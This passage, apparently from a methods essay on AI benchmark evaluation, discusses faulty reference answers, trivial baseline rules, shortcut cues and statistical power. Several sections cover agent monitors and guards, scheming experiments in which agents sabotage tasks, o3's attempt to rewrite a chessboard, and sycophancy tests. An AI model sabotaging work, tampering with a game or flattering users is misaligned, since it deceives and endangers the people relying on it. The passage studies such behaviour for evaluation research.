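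But poor references do not fully explain lead-3's success in 2017. The experts also rated it well above See and colleagues' network, so the network was worse at summarizing. BART, released two years later, was about as good as lead-3.

The ratings also have weaknesses. The experts reached good agreement only after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores. Crowd workers' scores for the same summaries were almost uncorrelated with the experts'. If Kryściński and colleagues' raters were equally unreliable, ROUGE may be less flawed than their result suggests.

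Length was another possible explanation, since lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer than the references. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that people rated lead-3 6.23 out of 7 on average and the references 5.54. It estimated that lead-3 would score 5.68 if its summaries were as short as the references. Length therefore accounted for most of the gap, but even after this adjustment the references were no better than a rule that copies three sentences.

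Stiennon and colleagues then read the 20 of the 143 comparisons in which someone had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, probably because the highlights were written for people who had already seen the headline. In 10 of them, the reference contained information that was not in the article.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak et al., 2023) found that raters preferred most systems' summaries to the references on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, whose references are one sentence long. On XSum, the references averaged 0.37 out of 1 for faithfulness to the article, while an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 averaged 0.97. XSum's makers had used each article's opening sentence as the reference and deleted it from the article, so some facts in the references appeared nowhere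 in the remaining text. Lead-3 scores very badly on XSum, so a weak null does not guarantee that the references are good.

Zhang and colleagues also paid freelance writers for new summaries of 100 articles. On XSum, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness was negative with the old references and positive with the new ones. The metric was the same, so the old references must have caused much of the problem.

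Poor references could even put the best system below a trivial rule. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked people to choose among three systems' summaries of recent news. GPT-3's summary was the favourite for 58% of CNN articles, and the summary from BRIO, a system trained on the CNN/Daily Mail references, was the favourite for 36%. But on the CNN part of the old test set, GPT-3 scored 24.7 on ROUGE-L and BRIO scored 31.4. GPT-3 also scored below the published figures for lead-3, although the study did not compare the two directly.

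*Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) found the opposite. Its raters scored the references above the opening sentences and every model for both readability and relevance. Those criteria do not cover invented facts, which were XSum's worst fault. But Zhang and colleagues' raters also gave XSum's references low marks for relevance, so the two groups of raters disagreed on that criterion.

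*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the old references with summaries written by large language models. This should work well for spotting poor summaries, but it may favour systems that write like the model that produced the references. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses no reference summaries and tests model judges against the expert ratings from *SummEval*.

### Sixth place with one reference, first with another

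Translation researchers have tested the effect of references more directly. Every year the WMT conference has people rate competing translation systems. In 2019 they rated Facebook's English-to-German system highest, but among the seven top-rated systems it came sixth on BLEU.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that the references were too literal. Professional translators often keep the word order of the original, so BLEU rewards systems that do the same. For example, the usual German translation of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" follows the English phrase by phrase. Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to reword the references as much as possible without changing the meaning. One reworded version of the headline begins with the problems in Harlem's churches and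 ends with the silent bells.

With the rewritten references, Facebook's system came first, though by only 0.2 points. The rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings across all 22 systems also rose, from 0.72 to 0.79, and in a repeat on the 2018 competition, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91. Combining the original references with a second set of ordinary translations helped less, raising the 2019 figure to 0.75, probably because both sets were literal in the same way.

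Raters judged the rewritten references slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100). Freitag and colleagues suspect this is because literal translations are easier to check. But the originals ranked the systems worse, so a good translation can still be a poor standard for comparing other translations. An evaluator who relied only on people's ratings of the references would have kept the originals.

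### Ten wrong references in a hundred

In a test with right and wrong answers, wrong references can hide a large difference between a rule and a system. Suppose 10 of the 100 references in a two-option test are wrong. A cue rule, such as "pick the longer answer", agrees with all 10 wrong references and with 70% of the other 90, so it scores 73%. A system that gives the true answer 80% of the time, whether or not the reference is right, scores 74%. If the references were corrected, the rule would score 63% and the system 80%.

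| | Matches among 90 right references | Matches among 10 wrong references | Score on the test | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue rule | 63 | 10 | 73% | 63% |
| System | 72 | 2 | 74% | 80% |

The system loses eight points for being right when the reference is wrong, and gains two for making the same mistake as the reference. Its adjusted score is (74 − 73) / (100 − 73), or 0.04, against the reference answers, and (80 − 63) / (100 − 63), or 0.46, against the correct answers. An evaluator who trusted the references would conclude that the system had learned almost nothing except the cue.

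Wrong references cause this much damage only when they follow the cue. If a share *e* of the references in a two-option test is wrong at random, the expected gap between a system and a rule is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% wrong, a real gap of 17 points would shrink to 13.6. Random errors therefore reduce a good system's measured lead over a trivial rule, but they can't eliminate it unless about half the references are wrong.

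Errors in the reference answers can correlate with a cue if the people who wrote them relied on the same cue as the null model. Someone checking hundreds of answers in a hurry may accept longer, more confident ones, and a rule that favors longer answers will then match that person's mistakes.

A perfect system would score 90% on this test, so a system that scores 97% must be matching some of the wrong references, perhaps because it trained on them.

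### Passports, pandemics and sycophancy

Some reference answers in alignment tests were correct when written but may not stay correct. Turner found that 19 of the 256 TruthfulQA questions he examined (7.4%) were ambiguous because they did not specify a date, and he thought the answers to about 15 of them could plausibly change. They include when the most recent pandemic occurred and which books are still banned in France. Once the answer to such a question changes, a well-informed model will lose points on it, but a length rule's score will stay the same. The gap between them can therefore narrow even if models are improving. Putting a date in each question would fix this.

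Other reference answers are accurate but don't record what the benchmark is meant to measure. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a detector of alignment failures, on 24 benchmarks and checks individual items by hand. One benchmark, SycophancyEval, is meant to show whether models change their answers to agree with the user, but its label for the answering task records only whether the answer was correct. When the user expressed no opinion, 44 of 50 answers were already wrong, so an incorrect answer was poor evidence of sycophancy. A rule that flags every incorrect answer would match these labels perfectly without any information about the user's influence. The corrected label compares the answer with the one the model gives when the user expresses no opinion, and counts a move towards the user's suggestion as sycophancy.

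Across the 24 benchmarks, the checkers attributed 79 of the 289 items they classified to mistakes by the detector, and more than 79 to faulty labels and scoring.

Harm labels are often matters of judgement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's five scorers disagreed widely about the same answers, and in *Just Ask Jev* the labels for another benchmark, AbstentionBench, depended on which model judged the responses. People may agree more about whether something is unsafe than about why. Five reviewers checked every record in *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, before its release. They changed few of the safe and unsafe labels, but in 129 of the 497 unsafe records they corrected details such as the source of the risk or how the agent failed. Without those corrections, a score for explaining unsafe behaviour on ATBench would have deserved less trust than a score for detecting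 it.

### Which items to relabel

Evaluators rarely have time to relabel a whole benchmark. A good place to start is the items on which the trivial rule and a strong system disagree, because only those items affect the difference between their scores.

In the example with ten wrong references, the rule and the system would disagree on about 42 items if their mistakes on the other 90 were unrelated. Those 42 include eight of the ten items with wrong references. Correcting the eight references raises the system's score to 82% and lowers the rule's to 65%, which gives the true gap of 17 points. Both scores are still two points too high because the rule and the system both match the two remaining wrong references. To find such errors, the evaluator also needs to relabel a random sample of the items where the rule and the system agree.

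Checking only the items that strong systems get "wrong" can miss most of the errors in the reference answers, even though errors are common among those items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this on the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers have relabelled the set's 50,000 photographs twice, and about 11% of the original labels are wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, the figure is 61%, but these photographs contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. An evaluator who checked only these photographs and extrapolated from the 61% would greatly overestimate the number of errors. The corrections would also only raise the classifiers' scores, because the evaluator would not have looked for wrong labels that a classifier had matched.

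*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes a check in which one of its authors looked up the reference answers to 50 trivia questions. The benchmark had marked a model's answers correct for 25 of them and incorrect for the other 25. Three references were wrong, all for questions where it had marked the model's answer incorrect. This fits Guo's finding, although three errors are too few to estimate a rate.

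Agreement among strong systems can also suggest that references are wrong. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examines models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Several containers there can share one location, but the test's builder had recorded only one of them, so in 303 records the reference named a different container from the one in the text. The researchers checked four strong systems, which named the container in the text 98–99% of the time.

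Strong models may all make the same mistake. TruthfulQA exists because models repeat popular falsehoods, so if every model contradicts one of its reference answers, either the reference answer is wrong or the models share a misconception. Someone has to check a reliable source to find out which.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the answers of 114 models to find suspicious items in seven benchmarks. Item response theory relates success on each item to overall ability, so it can pick out items that better test takers tend to get wrong. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method is good at finding errors, but it can still miss many of them if the number of unflagged items is large.

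*RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people from long conversations, shows how to put an upper limit on that remainder. A model that had not helped to build the test flagged only 7 of 1,533 reference replies. A manual check of 119 unflagged items found no faulty references, which limits the rate of missed errors to about 2.5%. That rate would still allow 38 faulty references among the unflagged items, more than five times the number flagged, so a benchmark that needed a tighter limit would need a larger manual check.

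Relabelers should not know the existing reference answer, which answer came from the rule and which from the system, or whether an item belongs to the disagreements or the random sample. They may defer to an answer if they know that a leading model chose it. For the same reason, it is safer to have them answer the question from scratch than to have them approve or reject a proposed answer.

Even careful relabelling leaves some doubt. The two ImageNet relabellings, which used different procedures, agree for only 86% of the photographs on whether the original label was right. At least two people should therefore label each item independently, with "no single right answer" as an option. If informed people still disagree about whether a response is harmful, the evaluator can report that item separately, since neither a trivial rule nor a strong system can be clearly right about it.

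## What may be concluded when a null scores well, or badly?

Even when every reference answer is right, it is easy to read too much into a trivial rule's score. Scores alone do not show that models are cheating if the rule does well, that the test is clean if the rule does badly, or that the rule explains a model's behaviour if the model does no better than the rule.

### Riding an ox through the Sahara

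A classifier given only the hypotheses scores about 70% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs written by paid workers. A model trained on whole pairs could therefore have learned to ignore the premises. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model had done this. They imagine teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to use the giveaways if shown only half of each example, but may still learn the task properly if shown all of it.

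Their model, a version of RoBERTa, got 91% on SNLI when given both the premise and the hypothesis. They chose items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting classifier had answered correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed and the hypothesis stayed the same. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise she was walking the ox through a green field, so the hypothesis was false. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, so it is true. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and get the new item wrong.

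The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI items, with 50 in each cell.

| Label before the edit | Now true | Now possible | Now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | – | 76% | 76% |
| Possible | 42% | – | 78% |
| False | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's accuracy averages 73%, while a word-counting classifier that saw both sentences got 16%, so RoBERTa was evidently using the premises. But Srikanth and Rudinger overlook the 42% when they describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%. Workers often wrote "possible" hypotheses by adding a purpose or other detail, and that wording may have led RoBERTa to repeat its old answer. It may also be harder to see that a detailed sentence follows from another.

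Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is only a warning that a model might be ignoring the context. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that they edited the items by hand and tested one model on two datasets. It finds that models trained on full inputs may still rely on the partial-input shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

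In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) found some evidence that language models rely on cues. They trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects from moral judgement to law. The classifiers predicted the answers well on some benchmarks and not at all on others. Pacchiardi and colleagues then split the items by whether the classifier had got them right, and compared the results of up to 44 language models on the two groups. Where the classifier predicted well, the language models tended to do better on the items it had got right.

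They call this evidence inconclusive, and the gap could arise even if the language models don't rely on the words. Some items may be easier for any model. A shared bias towards one answer would also produce a gap. Suppose half the correct answers are "no", the classifier always answers "no", and a language model answers "no" whenever it is unsure. The language model will do better on the items the classifier gets right, even though the classifier has found no cue. This may be why some language models showed a large gap even on benchmarks where the classifier scored poorly.

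### Three levels of evidence

Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who audited tests of guards for AI agents, separate three claims about a cue:

| Claim | What the evaluator measures | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cue predicts the labels | The score of a rule that sees only the cue | No real system may use the cue |
| The cue goes with a system's decisions | How much the decisions differ when the cue is present, among comparable items | Something that accompanies the cue may drive the decisions |
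| Changing only the cue changes the decisions | How the decisions differ between each item and its edited copy | The edit may also have changed something relevant |

A high score from a trivial baseline supports only the claim that the cue it uses predicts the labels. Pacchiardi and colleagues' split also shows that the cue is correlated with the models' success. Neither result shows what would happen if the cue changed.

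A null can score well on a dataset even when a monitor tested on the same data uses more than the null's heuristic. In LinuxArena, a collection of records of AI agents working on live software, the average length of an agent's commands separates attacks from honest work with an AUC of .910. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 also separated them well, so it might have been responding to length. But when Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared records within broad bands of similar length, the monitor still had an AUC of .896 while length had only .607, so the monitor was using more than length.

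AgentHarm-Traj labels some identical actions safe in one context and unsafe in another. A guard that judged by the action alone would give the same risk score both times. TS-Guard's average risk score was .922 in the unsafe contexts and .413 in the safe ones. This is good evidence that TS-Guard responds to context, though not necessarily to the part of the context that makes the action unsafe.

A trivial rule may also score well only in domains covered by its training data. On AgentDojo-Traj, a lookup table of each tool's usual label had an F1 of .901 when the training and test data covered the same domains. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger held out a whole domain from training, the F1 fell to .495, little better than the .448 from calling every step unsafe. An evaluator who saw only the .901 might wrongly conclude that any guard could exploit tool names in any domain.

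To test whether a cue affects decisions, an evaluator has to change the cue and nothing else that matters. Decisions can also differ by chance. If a guard blocks a borderline step half the time, its decisions on two identical copies will differ in half of all pairs. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran each version three times, compared blocking rates, and included a control edit that should have made no difference. Their edits changed Claude Haiku 4.5's blocking rate by 8 percentage points in one test and 11 in another, but GPT-5.6 Luna's by about one point at most. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so only its false alarms changed.

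The same cue can affect one system and barely affect another. Good evidence that particular models cheat on a test therefore doesn't show that models in general do.

### Guessing the question

A baseline that scores well may not be trivial. When Chandak and colleagues' small language model scored 83% on TruthfulQA without being shown the questions, it may have recognised some of the true answers.

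In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. They gave four open models only the answer options from ARC (science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the rule of always choosing the letter that is most often correct, by as much as 33 percentage points.

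To test whether memorisation could explain the result, the researchers restored the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that had memorised the right letter could succeed. The models beat the baseline only once, by a very small margin. They also did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately, so comparing the options must have helped them.

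Some of that gain may have come from working out the missing question. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 to guess the question from the options and then answer its own guess. They examined 50 ARC items that it got right this way. In 43, one of the options could answer the guessed question, and in 18 of those the guess meant the same as the real question. None of the guesses matched the real question when LLaMA-2 got the item wrong.

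Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and read what some of them wrote while reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. The written reasoning contained five strategies:

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Living things need energy to survive |
| Ruling out a false option | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
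| Noticing what options share | Three of these are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It is probably about getting reliable results |
| Using a superficial cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases it answered correctly and 9% of those it answered incorrectly. (This 83% is unrelated to the TruthfulQA result.) But written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer. GPT-5 could predict the models' answers from their reasoning more than 90% of the time, which shows that the reasoning and answers are consistent, but not that one caused the other.

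If a science test is meant to measure knowledge, an options-only model that rejects an option because spiders don't eat grass is using the ability being tested, and subtracting its score would remove part of what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a two-option test of truthfulness has no artifacts. Without the questions, a language model recognises the true statement in 60 of 100 items and guesses the rest, so it averages 80%. With the questions, it knows 70 answers and averages 85%. Its adjusted score is 0.70 against guessing but only 0.25 against its own options-only result. An evaluator who blamed artifacts for the difference would be mistaken, because the null model includes the knowledge that the test is meant to measure, a problem called the Narcissus effect.

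But the models' knowledge doesn't show that the test is sound either. One ARC item offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as ways to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, and the engine was correct. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the bottle. Gemini may know a great deal of chemistry, but the original item was still flawed. The 2024 study also concluded that guessing the question could not account for all of the models' success, so artifacts may account for some of it.

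### Six code words

A low score for a trivial rule is just as easy to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two versions of SNLI to show why. In one, they copied every item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier sees the same sentence with three different labels, so it can do no better than chance, but a model that sees the premise can read the answer directly from it.

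A premise-only classifier would expose this trick, so Feng and colleagues also hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence:

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | True | Possible | False |
| Premise contains C | False | True | Possible |
| Premise contains E | Possible | False | True |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so neither word predicts the label alone, but the two together always determine it. A model could learn these nine combinations and score 100% without understanding either sentence, and neither partial-input baseline would detect this shortcut.

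Nobody would write a real test like this, but Feng and colleagues found a weaker form of the problem in the original SNLI. A version of the language model BERT given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items the first version got wrong, which researchers had been treating as the hard ones. For example, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" is false for a premise whose last noun is "camera".

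Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word seems useless to a person. That is debatable, since someone might reasonably guess that a boy facing a camera is smiling. But the classifier solved those items with very little of the premise, so they were easier than they seemed.

An honesty test could have the same fault. Suppose the writers of the honest messages pasted phrases from a company's sales report, including its odd abbreviation for the financial year, while the writers of the dishonest messages typed theirs from scratch. If the abbreviation varies from report to report, a classifier given only the messages might not tell the two kinds apart, and neither would one given only the reports. But a rule that counts the abbreviations shared by a message and its report would separate them without checking any claims.

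A null can also score badly because the test has too few items. If a rule gets 52 of 100 two-option items right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and a true accuracy of 60% would be a serious problem for the test.

Evaluators can try more rules, but not every possible one. Feng and colleagues point out that a complete list of the necessary checks would amount to a rule-based solution to the task itself. A null that scores badly is therefore evidence against only the shortcuts it could have found.

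### What does the chimpanzee know?

In *Not Null Enough*, Bausman and Halina (2018) object to the habit, in ecology and animal psychology, of treating a simple explanation that fits the results as correct until someone disproves it.

Their ecological example is Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, which explains why some species are common and others rare without appealing to differences between species. It uses only chance births and deaths, immigration and the appearance of new species. Their psychological example concerns chimpanzees, which prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. Most researchers think that chimpanzees keep track of what others see. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees follow rules about behaviour instead, such as "if there is a clear line from an animal's eyes to the food, it will defend the food."

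Supporters of both theories call them null hypotheses because the theories are simpler than their rivals. They then require everyone else to reject the null first, and they accept it as the best explanation if nobody can. Bausman and Halina call such a theory a "pseudo-null".

They argue that the null hypothesis has a special status in experiments for a good reason. Researchers hold other influences constant or spread them randomly between groups, and they can measure how much variation those influences cause. If they can't reject the null, they have failed to detect a treatment effect amid known noise, and nobody takes that as a discovery about the noise.

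The hypothesis that chimpanzees follow rules about behaviour is a rival account of how they think, not a model of noise, so it needs evidence of its own. According to Bausman and Halina, its supporters have mostly not looked for any, because they regard it as the null. They also tend to produce its "predictions" only after seeing the results, by adding whatever rule the chimpanzees would have needed.

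These theories can't be defended on the grounds that they are simpler. The neutral model leaves out competition, yet it has three adjustable parameters, one more than an older model that includes competition. Other ecologists have shown that a community shaped by strong differences between species can look exactly like a neutral one.

Bausman explains that if a null model reproduces a pattern, the pattern no longer supports the original explanation, but it doesn't support the null model either. Hubbell kept to this limit in 1979, when he concluded only that a common tree need not be a superior competitor. By 2006 he was arguing that a good fit shifted the burden of proof to anyone with a more complex theory. To claim that chance dominates in a particular forest, he would need independent evidence that the chance processes operate there.

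*Null Versus Neutral Models* also objects that ecologists can rarely measure the neutral model's main parameters, so they guess them or adjust them to the data, which may bias the test towards a good fit. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a trivial rule until it matches a language model's score gives the rule the same advantage.

Zhang gives null models a narrower role and compares them to Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, in which two groups end up strongly segregated even if each person wants only a third of their neighbours to be from their own group. Schelling's model shows that segregation alone is not proof of extreme prejudice, though it doesn't show that racism is unimportant in real cities. Researchers can use a null model to challenge an obvious explanation in the same way, but Zhang thinks they have no duty to test one before they pursue their own ideas.

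Other ecologists do see such a duty. Donald Strong, Lee Ann Szyska and Simberloff argued in 1979 that the null hypothesis has "logical primacy", meaning that a theory's fit to the data is no evidence for it until researchers have excluded the null. The definition in Gotelli and Graves's book suggests why. If the data look as they would without the mechanism, they are no reason to believe in it.

If a null model matches a model's benchmark score, the evaluator can no longer use that score as evidence that the model has the trait. The match isn't evidence that the model lacks the trait, and researchers may have other experiments that the null model can't explain.

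### Scheming or playing a part?

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with the ape language studies and want scheming experiments to include proper controls. Suppose an AI agent sabotages its task in 12 of 100 runs when its instructions give it a motive. If it also does so in 10 of 100 runs without the motive, there is little difference to explain. If it does so in only 1 of 100 runs without the motive, the difference is very unlikely to be due to random error.

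Random error is a proper null hypothesis here because everyone agrees that agents make mistakes, and the runs without a motive show how often. But critics of scheming research may also suggest that the agent is only playing a part, because its instructions read like the start of a story about a treacherous machine. This explanation is closer to Povinelli's than to random error, since it is a rival account of why the agent sabotages its task. It fits the counts of 12 and one just as well as scheming does, because the instructions that give the agent a motive also give it the part to play.

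A researcher who believes the agent is scheming can therefore reply that supporters of a simpler explanation must do more than name it. They should say in advance what they expect, for instance that the sabotage will stop when the same motive appears in dull office correspondence. But continued sabotage wouldn't prove scheming either, because the agent may have no hidden plan and may just have learned in training that certain shortcuts earn high scores.

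The ape language research supports both sides of this exchange. Terrace proposed a simpler explanation for Nim's signs and had direct evidence for it in his recordings of the trainers' prompts. A critic of scheming research who wants to claim more than "not proven" needs comparable evidence.

The dispute also matters less when the question is whether an agent is dangerous to use, because an agent that deletes a company's files does the same damage even if it is playing a part. To show that kind of danger, it may be enough to rule out random error and show that the behaviour occurs in realistic conditions. Researchers have to rule out much more to show that an agent has covert goals. OpenAI's o3 model was clearly not just making bad moves when it tried to rewrite the chessboard, but the attempts alone don't show what it was trying to achieve.

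Failing to find a difference is often weak evidence of safety. Suppose the motive raises the rate of sabotage from 1% to 4%. With 100 runs in each condition, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the increase only about one time in ten. If the test missed it, a report of "no evidence of scheming" would be accurate, but a reader could easily be wrong to conclude that the agent is safe.

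### The cost of being wrong

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive and often a 20% risk of missing a real effect. Bausman and Halina trace the choice between these risks back to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who in 1933 compared it to deciding how many judges must agree before a court convicts a prisoner. That number depends on the punishment and on the danger a released criminal poses. Mathematics can only show how to control the two risks.

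Requiring strong evidence to reject the null hypothesis can make an alignment evaluation safer or riskier, depending on what the null hypothesis is. In a test of honesty, the null hypothesis is that the model lacks the trait, so a demanding standard protects people from trusting a dishonest model. The same standard makes it easier for a dangerous model to pass a test of scheming, where the null hypothesis is that the model is harmless. That mistake is much more serious than overlooking some competition between birds, which is the risk ecologists take when they prefer strict null models.

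A simple rule from decision theory takes the costs into account. Delaying a model's release is worthwhile if

probability of danger > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should delay the release whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, even if the model is probably safe.

Null models still matter when the burden of proof falls on the developer, because they affect the estimated probability that a flagged model is a schemer. Suppose 5% of models like the one being tested are schemers, and an evaluation flags 80% of schemers. The probability then depends on how often the evaluation flags models that are not scheming, which a control condition or a null model helps to estimate.

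| Harmless models that the evaluation flags | Probability that a flagged model is scheming |
|---|---|
| 40% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 46% |

With a threshold of 10%, a flag from the first evaluation falls just short of justifying a delay, and a flag from the second easily justifies one. Nobody knows the real figures for scheming, partly because researchers lack examples they can confidently label. People also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be, so a developer and a regulator could accept the same result and still make different decisions.

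Different uses of a result require different standards of proof. If there is a 46% chance that the model is a schemer, the developer has good reason to delay the release, but anyone who announces that it is a schemer is more likely than not to be wrong.

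## How should null models be built for a new alignment evaluation?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model agrees with users who state a mistaken view. The planned test has 500 items. Each contains a factual question, a message giving the user's view, and two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The model picks the reply it would send. This test and its scores are invented.

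In the first draft the user is always mistaken, so a rule that always disagrees scores 100%. The evaluator then rewrites some items so that the user is right. The final test covers 50 topics with ten items each. In every topic the user is mistaken in six items and right in four, so always disagreeing scores 60%.

### What each null leaves out

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a four-step procedure from psychological testing. Researchers state what they want to infer from a score, list the conditions that would make the inference valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the claim to fit the evidence. Here the evaluator wants to infer that a high-scoring model keeps to a correct answer when a user contradicts it. The inference fails if the score comes from a habit of disagreeing or from the wording of the replies, and the evaluator can build a null model for each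 possibility.

| Null model | What it uses | What it leaves out | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | The whole item | 50% |
| Label frequency: always disagree | Which reply disagrees with the user | Whether the user is right | 60% |
| Position: always option A | The order of the replies | All the text | 50% |
| Surface features | Length, negation and hedging in the replies | What the replies mean, the question and the user's view | 63% |
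| Partial input | The words of the replies | The question and the user's view | 66% |

The position rule scores 50% because the evaluator put the correct reply first in half of each topic's items. The effect of label frequency is harder to remove by balancing and is easy to overlook. In R-Judge, models label records of AI agents as safe or unsafe, and the main metric is F1. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690 on R-Judge, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

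The partial-input model is a simple classifier that counts words. A language model would be a poor choice because it could identify the true reply using information from its training.

### Deciding on the rules first

The evaluator should choose the nulls before seeing any model's score. Someone who already knows that a favoured model got 78% may stop looking for stronger nulls once the best one reaches 66%. Trying too many nulls is also a problem, since the best of twenty worthless rules will score about 54% on 500 two-option items by luck.

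In the example, the evaluator writes 100 practice items on ten other topics and develops the nulls on those. The evaluator then publishes the code, the features and the data-splitting method, with a date, before running the models.

Published audits often fall short of this standard, and some researchers acknowledge it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger set one of their rules for AgentDojo-Traj after inspecting the data, so they call it a diagnostic rather than a preregistered test. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but the notes had no independent timestamps, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore treat all their analyses as exploratory.

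Among the first seven models tested, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed to be less safe on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Holding out whole topics

The evaluator trains the partial-input classifier on 40 topics, tests it on the other ten, and repeats this until every topic has been in the test set. The classifier scores 66%. It would have scored 74% if the evaluator had split the items at random, because a classifier can learn from nine other items about vaccines, for example, which words go with the correct side of that topic.

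The difference can be much larger. On AgentDojo-Traj, the F1 of Demirkiran and Ernstberger's lookup table of tool names fell from .901 to .495 when they held out a whole domain. The table does well when the training data include the same tools, because 40 of the 51 tool names always carry the same label. But only 17.3% of steps use a tool that also appears in another domain. For the rest, the table had no entry and predicted the most common label.

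Other cues still work in held-out environments. In LinuxArena, a classifier that used short runs of characters from the agents' commands had an AUC of at least .900 in each of ten held-out environments. A new environment built by the same people would probably contain the same cue. The public LinuxArena data also repeat some records, once for each monitor that scored them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the copies before running their tests, because otherwise the same record could have been in both the training and test sets.

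A holdout usually lowers the null's score, which makes the model look better. In the example, a model that gets 78% has an adjusted score of 0.15 against the random-split classifier and 0.35 against the one tested on new topics. Which comparison is fairer depends on the model's training data. If that data included items from the same source, the model could have learned the same topic-specific cues, and 0.15 is the fairer figure. Otherwise, the random-split classifier had an advantage the model lacked, and 0.35 is fairer. An evaluator who doesn't know what the model trained on should report both scores.

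The same reasoning applies to the people who write the items. If five freelancers wrote 100 items each, the evaluator can hold out one writer at a time to see whether the classifier has learned anything besides the writers' personal habits.

### Planting a cue and a real signal

Nobody knows in advance how many artifacts a new test contains, so the evaluator has to try the null models on artificial items, much as Gotelli tried his on artificial grids. Gotelli started with a strong pattern and scrambled it step by step. Gotelli and Ulrich also describe the reverse, starting with random data and planting a pattern in a few places.

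For a real signal, the evaluator needs items in which the correct reply depends only on what the nulls leave out. One set of four might look like this, with the replies "Yes, it is" and "No, it isn't" in the same order each time:

| Question | User's view | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | Yes, it is |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | No | Yes, it is |
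| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | Yes | No, it isn't |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | No, it isn't |

A rule that uses only the replies makes the same choice on all four items and is right on two. Always agreeing or always disagreeing with the user also gets two right. A short program with the answer key gets all four, so its adjusted score is 1 against every null. If a null does much better than 50% across many such sets, it is using information it was supposed to leave out.

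To plant a cue, the evaluator adds an opening word to each reply in a set of otherwise balanced items. In 80% of the items, the correct reply begins with "Sure" and the wrong one with "Well". In the rest, the words are swapped. The partial-input classifier should learn this pattern and score about 80%. The surface-feature classifier should stay near 50%, because the two words have the same length and neither is a negation or a hedge. A program that always picks "Sure" would have an adjusted score of 0.60 against the surface-feature classifier and about zero against the partial-input classifier. An evaluator who used only the surface-feature classifier would wrongly conclude that the program resists pressure.

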